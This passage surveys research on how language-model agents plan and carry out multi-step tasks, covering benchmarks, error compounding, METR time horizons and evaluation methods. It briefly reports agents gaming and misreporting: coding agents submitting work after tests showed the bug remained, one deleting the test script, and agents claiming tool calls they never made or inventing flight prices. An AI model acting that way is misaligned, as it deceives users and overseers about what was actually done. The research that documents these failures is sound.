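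Gemini solved about 58% of these tasks but found a shortest plan for only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. Most were presumably only slightly longer, since the plan lengths on the published graph stayed close to the optimum. Still, these totals are less impressive than Bohnet and colleagues' claim that Gemini tracks the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision.

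When each tower contained two goal blocks, Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. The order of clearing the towers matters more in this version, and Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini switches to a less efficient strategy.

They also rewrote the tasks as abstract graphs that didn't mention blocks or towers. Gemini still found shortest plans but began to fail earlier, intermittently from about 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150.

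### What makes a planning task hard

A task can be hard because of its structure or because of how it is described. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi separated the two in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026). They measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan and looked for a way to estimate that length without solving the task.

The best estimate came from h_add, an old planning heuristic that treats facts as if they never stop being true. A fact that is true at the start scores 0. Any other fact scores 1 plus the total score of the preconditions of the action that produces it, using whichever action gives the lowest result. The estimate is the sum of the scores of the facts in the goal.

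In the shop, "held" takes 1 action, because hold_order produces it and "pending" is already true. The new address takes 2 actions, 1 for change_address plus the 1 for "held". The other goal fact, "pending", takes 0 because it is true at the start. The estimate is therefore 2, while the shortest plan has 3 actions. The heuristic leaves out release_order because it does not account for hold_order making "pending" false.

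Despite such errors, h_add ranked tasks by difficulty well. Its average rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan was 0.93 in three domains, compared with 0.66 for counting the objects. The test covered only small tasks, whose shortest plans had at most 12 actions.

Debnath and colleagues then changed the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks but kept the structure fixed. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names and 40% when meaningless tokens replaced all the names of actions and predicates (the properties and relations in the facts). The shortest plans stayed the same length, so the change of names alone caused the drop. The much smaller loss for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that newer models depend less on familiar names, although the two studies used different tasks. Lee and colleagues renamed tools to suit small models and found that clear names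 still help these models.

Difficulty may also depend on the kind of reasoning a task requires. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Some asked whether an action was applicable or what state it would produce. Others asked whether a state was reachable at all, or which facts every valid plan must make true at some point, such as "held" in the shop example.

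They compared several statistical models of the answers. One with two separate abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity:

P(correct) = σ(ability 1 − difficulty 1) × σ(ability 2 − difficulty 2)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is only 0.18.

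Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which mainly concerns single actions and their effects, but barely improved the second, which concerns what is reachable. Eight of the models were able to keep lists of visited states and dead ends in files, but for seven of them, doing so didn't raise overall accuracy above that of ordinary reasoning. None of the models was near the size of the strongest commercial ones, so the second ability may still improve in larger models.

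### Planning in advance against acting step by step

A model can write a complete plan before acting, or it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,800 episodes with 50 tasks, of which 40 were solvable. The models read the tasks in ordinary English, while a hidden PDDL version determined which actions were applicable.

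The tests of planning in advance used six ways of prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The tests of acting used three agent designs. Agents could call tools to inspect the task or the current state, and tools to change the state. An inapplicable action ended the episode immediately, because such an action would be dangerous in some real systems. The table gives each model's best result on the solvable tasks.

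| Model | Planning in advance | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Inapplicable actions caused most of the failures. They occurred in 89% of the failed plans written in advance and ended 84% of the failed step-by-step episodes. The agents could have checked the current state before acting, but only 7.3% of their actions followed such a check, and in 58% of the episodes with at least one action they never checked it.

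Acting step by step need not have been worse. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this with a simple construction:

1. The agent spends its first four calls reading the overview, the list of objects, the list of actions and the current state. It now has all the information that the advance planner had.
2. It writes a complete plan internally, exactly as the advance planner would.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and then submits the result.

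This takes five more calls than the plan has actions. The budget was three times the length of the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20 calls, so a shortest plan of ten steps needed 15 of the 30 calls allowed. Every successful plan written in advance would have fitted within the budget, so the environment didn't force the lower scores.

The proof shows that a better agent was possible, but not why these agents did worse. Skipping the state checks can't be the whole reason, since the advance planners couldn't check the state either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. The agents may also have done worse because they couldn't take back an action that had ended the episode, whereas a model writing a plan can correct its draft before submitting it.

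Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review each proposed action, didn't help. The critic had the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state directly. Its objections also used up calls, and 15% of episodes on solvable tasks ran out of them with the critic, compared with 0.6% without it.

The scores probably understate how well such agents would do in a system that tolerates mistakes, as the shop's software does. A bigger limitation is that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used older models without built-in reasoning, because researchers had developed the prompting methods for such models. The results are useful for comparing the two ways of working, but they don't show how well current agents plan.

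### Newer models with feedback

A test of newer models seems to give the opposite result. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models either for a complete plan or for the next one to three actions in a task already under way. All twelve did better on the next actions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Complete plan | Next one to three actions |
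|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 |

The two studies measure different things. *Agent Planning Benchmark* gave models a record of earlier actions and results, which they had to continue by at most three actions. An agent must build that record itself, and a long task needs many correct steps in a row. A model judged the answers, so the scores are less certain than a validator's.

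Adding irrelevant tools also reduced accuracy more for complete plans than for next actions. When Sun and colleagues added up to ten that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its share of correct next actions fell from 85.3% to 78.7%.

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on whole tasks. The models played five kinds of visual puzzle, such as rotating pipe segments until they connect or moving plugs until no ropes cross, and saw a new picture after each move. GPT-6 Astra completed 49.8% of the puzzles, GPT-5.6-Sol 19.8%, GPT-5.5 8.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.2%. Even on the easier half, the strongest model did worse than people had in an earlier round of testing.

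Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.2% on the puzzles but produced 245 valid PDDL plans, so the pictures are probably a large part of the difficulty. A model that misreads a picture can choose a sensible move for the wrong position. Because the puzzles test perception and planning together, the scores don't show how well the models would act step by step on a written task such as the address change.

### Recognising that a task has no solution

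An agent also has to notice when no valid plan exists. If the customer's parcel has already left, the agent should say so instead of trying one tool after another. A single valid plan proves that a task is solvable, but proving that it is unsolvable means ruling out every possible plan. For a small task, a program can do this by listing all the states reachable from the start and checking that none satisfies the goal. Counting valid plans, as Corrêa and colleagues did, doesn't measure whether a model can recognize an unsolvable task.

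The older models in the test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), although the instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable. Of the 22 correct declarations by advance planners, 13 concerned the same task, in which a robot had no usable gripper. In 1,440 episodes with solvable tasks, the models wrongly declared a task unsolvable only once.

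Reasoning models can miss that a task is unsolvable or wrongly conclude that a solvable task has no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. In the tests by Goebel and Zips, o1 sometimes concluded that a competition problem had no solution and wrote no plan, although the classical planner solved all but two of the 93 problems.

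Sun and colleagues tested newer models on 400 unsolvable tasks of four kinds. The table gives the percentage that each model correctly rejected.

| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Necessary tool removed | Necessary image unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

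These rates are much higher than 8.9%, but not only because the models are newer, since GPT-4o also did far better here than in the PDDL-based test. Some of these tasks are probably easier to reject. A contradiction may be visible in the request itself, whereas a missing truck may only become a problem many steps into a plan.

Each of the four models rejected fewer than half of the tasks with missing information. Outside a benchmark, such a task may still have a solution. If a customer requests an address change without giving the new address, the agent can ask for the address.

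## How errors build up while a plan is carried out

A valid plan can still fail when an agent carries it out. The shop's agent might plan to find, hold, change and release an order, then miscopy the order number as 48231 in the second call and put a stranger's order on hold. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning, which is deciding on the steps, from execution, which is carrying them out. They argue that critics often mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning. A model that follows the right procedure for many steps before making a mistake must have known the procedure.

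An agent has to write each call itself, often with details from earlier results, so it can make a mistake in any call. An ordinary program can run a finished plan without such mistakes.

### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is then:

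success over t steps = p × p × … × p = p^t

With p = 0.99, the agent completes the shop's four-call plan 96% of the time. If ten orders need the same change, the agent must make 40 calls, and it completes all of them without a mistake only 67% of the time.

The horizon length H is the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

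H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. The table gives other values, rounded to the nearest step.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The 50% horizon is the number of steps after which an agent's chance of having made no errors falls to 50%. When accuracy per step is close to 100%, this horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

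People have drawn opposite conclusions from the formula. In 2023, Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" to argue that any constant error rate ruins a long enough task. Sinha and colleagues emphasise how much small gains in accuracy matter. A rise from 99% to 99.5% looks like stalled progress on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete.

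### A running sum with the plan supplied

To test execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote down the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the totals are 88 and 57.

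They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. According to the formula, a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model started out nearly perfect, so its accuracy had dropped along the way.

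When the models only looked up words or only added pairs of numbers, they were almost perfect over many turns. Keeping a running total was harder, and combining it with the lookups was harder still. An agent in the shop has a similar job, because it must remember which orders it has put on hold while it looks up the next one.

### How past errors cause new ones

Accuracy could drop because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. To be correct at that turn, the model only had to add the new number to the last total in the conversation, even if that total was wrong.

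Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. At the same conversation length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Because they chose the errors themselves, the experiment shows that past errors cause new ones, and the further drop can't be explained by some runs being harder than others.

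Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in those histories. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as it contained more errors. This may be because language models learn to write likely continuations, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

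The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results instead of likely text, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning was not enough, since Gemma 3 models still got worse when the history contained flawed reasoning.

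Self-conditioning may also affect agents in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are only suggestive, because an agent can repeat itself for other reasons.

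Showing the model only the most recent turns also helped, but the running-sum task suits this method unusually well because the last total contains all the information needed to continue. In other tasks, an agent that could no longer see the turn where it put an order on hold might never release the order.

### How far reasoning extends a single turn

In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

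The compounding formula gives an error rate of one in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,900 for Claude. Their accuracies per step differ by only 0.04 percentage points, but GPT-5's list is five times as long. These rates exclude any mistakes the models caught while reasoning. The task is also easier than most long plans, because a model can add a list of numbers in any order, whereas the shop's calls work in only a few orders.

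### Steps that change the system and steps that only read it

The formula treats every mistake as fatal, but an unnecessary call to find_order does no damage. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the type of step matters. They used τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. For each run, they counted how much the number of state-changing calls and the number of read-only calls differed from those in a successful reference run. The table shows how much each extra or missing call reduced the odds of success.

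| Model | Domain | State-changing call | Read-only call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |

The first three read-only effects in the table are too small to distinguish from zero. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% success means odds of 4. For Claude in the airline domain, one extra or missing state-changing call would cut the odds from 4 to 0.16, or 14% success. One extra or missing read-only call would lower success from 80% to 76%.

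Part of this contrast comes from how τ-bench scores runs. It compares the final database with the one the reference calls produce, so a run with an extra refund fails almost by definition, while an extra lookup leaves the database unchanged. Counting calls also misses some serious errors, such as when an agent puts the wrong order on hold but makes the same number of state-changing calls as the reference run.

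The finding still changes the formula's prediction for a long run, because state-changing calls made up only 14% to 18% of all steps. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, but if only 15 of those steps can ruin the task, it succeeds 86% of the time. The 86% figure is too high for runs in which a bad lookup leads to a bad change. For example, if find_order returns two orders and the agent picks the wrong one, the mistake does no harm until the agent calls hold_order.

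Because state-changing calls are rare, checking only those calls adds fairly little overhead. Cuadron and colleagues had the agent ask the user for confirmation before each one, which interrupts about one turn in six. Together with reminders of the rules and summaries of the earlier conversation, this raised Qwen3-Thinking's success by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks. The user was simulated, so the test doesn't show how carefully a busy customer would read repeated confirmation requests.

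### Noticing and repairing errors

An agent that can repair its mistakes lasts longer than its accuracy per step suggests. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of lasting errors is:

lasting errors per step = (1 − p) × (1 − r)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors is left with lasting errors on 0.1% of steps. Its 50% horizon is then 693 steps instead of 69, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. This calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take, and some errors can't be repaired, such as a mistaken payment that has already settled.

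An agent can repair a mistake most easily when the system reports it and lets the agent try again, as the shop's software does after a change_address call made too early. The agents in the planning tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues could not retry, because an inapplicable action ended the episode.

An agent may see an error message and still not fix the error. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collects runs in which coding agents ran a test, got output showing that the bug was still there, and submitted their work anyway. One agent deleted the test script before submitting. The benchmark deliberately selects such runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail this way.

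Asking a model to check itself has had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total in every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, give the checking to a separate agent. Their system splits a long task into rounds:

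1. A manager reads a record of what is done and what remains, and defines the next subtask. It can't touch the outside system.
2. An executor carries out the subtask without seeing the full history of earlier rounds.
3. An auditor inspects the outside system with read-only tools and reports what has changed.
4. The manager updates the record from the audit, and the next round begins.

The executor's report never counts as proof that the work is done. In the shop, if an executor reports that it has released an order, the manager marks the release as complete only after the auditor has found the order pending. Later steps therefore can't rely on a false report unless the auditor also makes a mistake.

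With Qwen 3.7-Plus in every role, this system completed 80.7% of the tasks in WeaveBench, a test of computer work that mixes screens and command lines. The same model completed 51.8% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, without the extra roles. The gains were smaller on command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 69.7% to 77.2%, and on desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, from 2.8% to 8.3%. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the audits and how much from the executor's shorter context. The low scores on OSWorld 2.0 show that better bookkeeping can't make up for steps the model is unable to do.

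### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person instead of by the number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times of the other tasks. An agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

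P(success) = σ(b × (ln H − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again turns a number into a probability. When t equals H, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so H is the model's 50% time horizon. H measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

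METR counts a task as long only if it is coherent and hard to split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. By that standard, GPT-5's list of 2,176 words is not a long task, because several people could each add up part of it.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and were getting harder to measure. Their update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For recent models, Ma and colleagues cite a METR estimate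 of about four months, or an eightfold increase per year. If the compounding formula held exactly, each doubling would require halving the error rate per step, such as by raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. The horizon can therefore grow rapidly even as gains in accuracy on single steps get smaller.

The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Measured human times are particularly scarce for long tasks. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates.

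The same proportional increase in task length, measured by how long humans take, can require different gains in ability from a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

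### Why a 50% horizon is not a guarantee

A model with a 10-hour horizon should fail about half of the 10-hour tasks in METR's set and will fail some much shorter ones too. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. If the same ratio held, the model with a 10-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks up to about 1 hour and 50 minutes long.

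These two GPT-5 figures also show where the compounding formula goes wrong. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. It was shorter, so GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than the formula predicts. For tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.1%, whereas METR's curve through the two figures gives about 13%.

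Differences between tasks probably explain much of this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin flip, the agent would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Steps within a plan can differ in the same way. A plan with three calls that never fail and one that fails half the time succeeds 50% of the time, and adding twenty more easy calls would hardly change that. A developer therefore can't use an average success rate to predict how reliable the agent will be on a particular task, and would need to run that task repeatedly to find out.

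The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are well specified and have clear success criteria, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. The new tests include some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

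Horizons for everyday work may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons at 80% success from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with data on work inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimates are extrapolations, not METR measurements. But METR does expect horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

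METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99% success, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Many businesses need at least that much reliability. At 99%, a shop that handles a thousand address changes a day would still get ten wrong.

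## What output-quality measures miss about execution

To change the address on a pending order, the shop's agent needs the plan "find, hold, change, release". If a model writes "find, hold, release, change" instead, the first three calls run, but releasing the order makes it pending again. The software rejects address changes on pending orders, so the parcel goes to the old house. Both plans contain the same four words, so a score that counts shared words and ignores their order gives the failing plan a perfect 1.0.

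Other scores take order into account. One counts the pairs of neighbouring steps that two plans share. Another uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of steps in the same order in both plans, with or without other steps in between. Both scores are lower for the failing plan, but they are also lower for plans with harmless changes. For example, if the customer has supplied the order number, the agent can put the order on hold before looking it up. The table compares that plan and the failing one with the reference plan, which is find, hold, change, release.

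| Measure | find, hold, release, change | hold, find, change, release |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, ignoring order | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Shared pairs of neighbouring steps | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Longest common subsequence | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Exact match | No | No |
| Validator | Fails at step 4 | Valid |

Only the validator distinguishes the plan that works from the one that doesn't, because the text scores don't measure what each step does.

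Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of exact words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The simplest version averages one list of numbers per word, so it ignores word order and gives the failing plan 1.0 as well. Newer embedding models account for word order, but their training mostly places texts on related subjects close together, and a working plan and a broken plan for the same task are closely related. Fluency scores such as perplexity depend only on how predictable the wording is, so a polished plan that fails can score better than a clumsy one that works.

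The table gives a mistake in the shop that each common measure can miss.

| Measure | What it examines | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap or embedding similarity | The plan and a reference text | The agent releases the order before changing the address |
| Fluency | The plan's wording | Any well-written plan that doesn't work |
| Model judge that reads the final message | The request and the agent's reply | The agent confirms a change that the software rejected |
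| Exact match to a reference sequence | The names and order of the calls | The order was already on hold, so the usual calls fail |
| Final state | The database after the run | The agent looked up three strangers' orders on the way |
| Success in a single run | One result | The agent fails the same task one time in ten |

### Plans that read well but don't run

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested early language models' plans for 88 household tasks, such as making breakfast. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task, and a simulated home was used to test whether its steps could run.

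| Source of the plans | Judged correct | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 77.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 49.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| People | 70.1% | 100% |

The largest model's plans looked better than the human ones, but almost none ran. People wrote their plans in an interface that allowed only the simulator's own actions, which guaranteed that the plans could run but limited what they could express. GPT-3 wrote in free text, so some of its plans failed only because the simulator didn't recognise the wording, as with "microwave the chocolate milk". Others broke a precondition, such as taking milk from a fridge that was still closed.

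Executability alone is also a poor measure. Most of GPT-2's executable plans ignored the requested task and repeated the example from the prompt. Human judges also sometimes accepted plans that left out obvious steps. For the task "Go to sleep", GPT-2 produced only the step "Go to bed".

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reported a gap between wording and execution in models' plans. It scored each plan against an optimal one, giving credit for similar action names, matching arguments and shared sequences of steps, with a penalty for the wrong length and a bonus for validity. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan were executable, while the classical planner's plans had 8.4 actions.

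That average depends heavily on the choice of models, many of which were small or old, such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows results for five of the stronger models on Blocksworld tasks.

| Model | Language-based score | Valid plans | Executable actions at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.72 | 14% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 27% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 31% | 2.5 |
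| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 | 63% | 4.2 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 94% | 4.8 |

o4-mini's plans were valid 94% of the time, which contradicts the study's conclusion that language models show no evidence of the reasoning that planning requires. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low result may be partly due to the set-up, since the model solved a higher share of the much larger tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used.

The language-based score correctly identified the best models but ranked some of the others inaccurately. Claude 3 Haiku produced less than half as many valid plans as Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored higher, even though validity counted toward the score.

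Comparing a plan with a reference can still show how close a failed plan came. In one of Armony and colleagues' examples, a small Qwen model began by lifting block a off block c, although block b was on top. A validator would stop there, but swapping a and b throughout and deleting two unnecessary steps turns the plan into the optimal one, so the model had most of the structure right.

A single reference is a poor target when a task has many good solutions. Huang and colleagues compared plans that different people had written for the same household task. They measured similarity as the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the longer plan. The highest score they found was 0.489, so a model that planned exactly like one person could score below half against another. For the same reason, BFCL compares states instead of calls in its longer conversations. Similarity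 and validity can also move in opposite directions, as in one test of Formal-LLM where more plans became valid while a text-similarity score fell.

### What a model judge can detect

Developers often ask a second language model whether an agent did its job. The result depends on what the judge reads and what it is told to check. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this with a simulated refund desk, where the agent must check that an order is eligible before refunding it. The software allows the refund either way, as a real payment system might.

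Mohammadi started with 100 correct runs and made 300 faulty ones by adding one mistake to each copy. Four of the six kinds of mistake, such as skipping the eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge based on Qwen2.5 14B that read only the customer's request and this reply caught between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind.

Those rates look useful, but the judge had no evidence of the faults. It also flagged some correct runs, and a faulty run with the same reply got the same verdict as its correct original. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

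discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the result was zero. Across all six kinds, the judge caught 61% of faults but flagged 33% of correct runs. If 5% of real refunds had a fault, only about 9% of the judge's flags would be right.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged every fault of the four kinds and none of the 100 correct runs. Yet it often failed to check the reply itself. In some runs, Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to the agent's message. The model flagged one of these promises every time, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions had a 99% detection rate, but it also flagged every correct run, so it could not distinguish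 faulty runs from correct ones.

These tests used two small models and artificial faults, so they don't show how well the strongest judges work. Studies of real agent runs give a more mixed picture:

- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers 30 judges and 931 runs on phones. On five sets of tasks, the best judge was right about 88% to 95% of runs. Judges sometimes rejected successful runs because the change, such as a deleted database entry, wasn't visible on the screen.
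- *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges with expert labels on 292 web tasks. When the general-purpose language models called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs.
- *BabelJudge* (2026) lists errors specific to judging agents, such as overlooking a wrong argument or a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

Judges can also score agents too highly. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge which rewards an agent's account of its work will pass failed runs that sound successful. Passing a failed run does more damage than rejecting a successful one if developers release the agent or use the judge's verdicts to train the next one.

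### How τ-bench checks the final database

A state check inspects the system instead of relying on the agent's account of it. The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test that Cuadron and colleagues also used. The agent has a written policy on matters such as refunds, and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

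In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. The instructions are this specific so that only one final database is correct. The score has two factors, each either 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain required facts, such as the amounts Mei Davis asked about. The agent may otherwise word its messages in any way.

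In the shop, this kind of check would accept the sequence "hold, find, change, release" and reject "find, hold, release, change". In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks.

### Correct results reached the wrong way

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may get a full score without succeeding at the task. For example, it could process a return without asking the customer for confirmation, which the policy requires, and the final database would be the same as if it had asked.

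Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench runs by three models. They used GPT-5 to check whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successful runs failed at least one check. The table gives the results for the retail tasks.

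| Model | Successful runs | Successful runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral scores higher than Kimi when only final states are graded, but lower when violations are also counted. In the airline tasks, Mistral often made up prices and flight details, while GPT-5 sometimes said it would take an action and never made the tool call.

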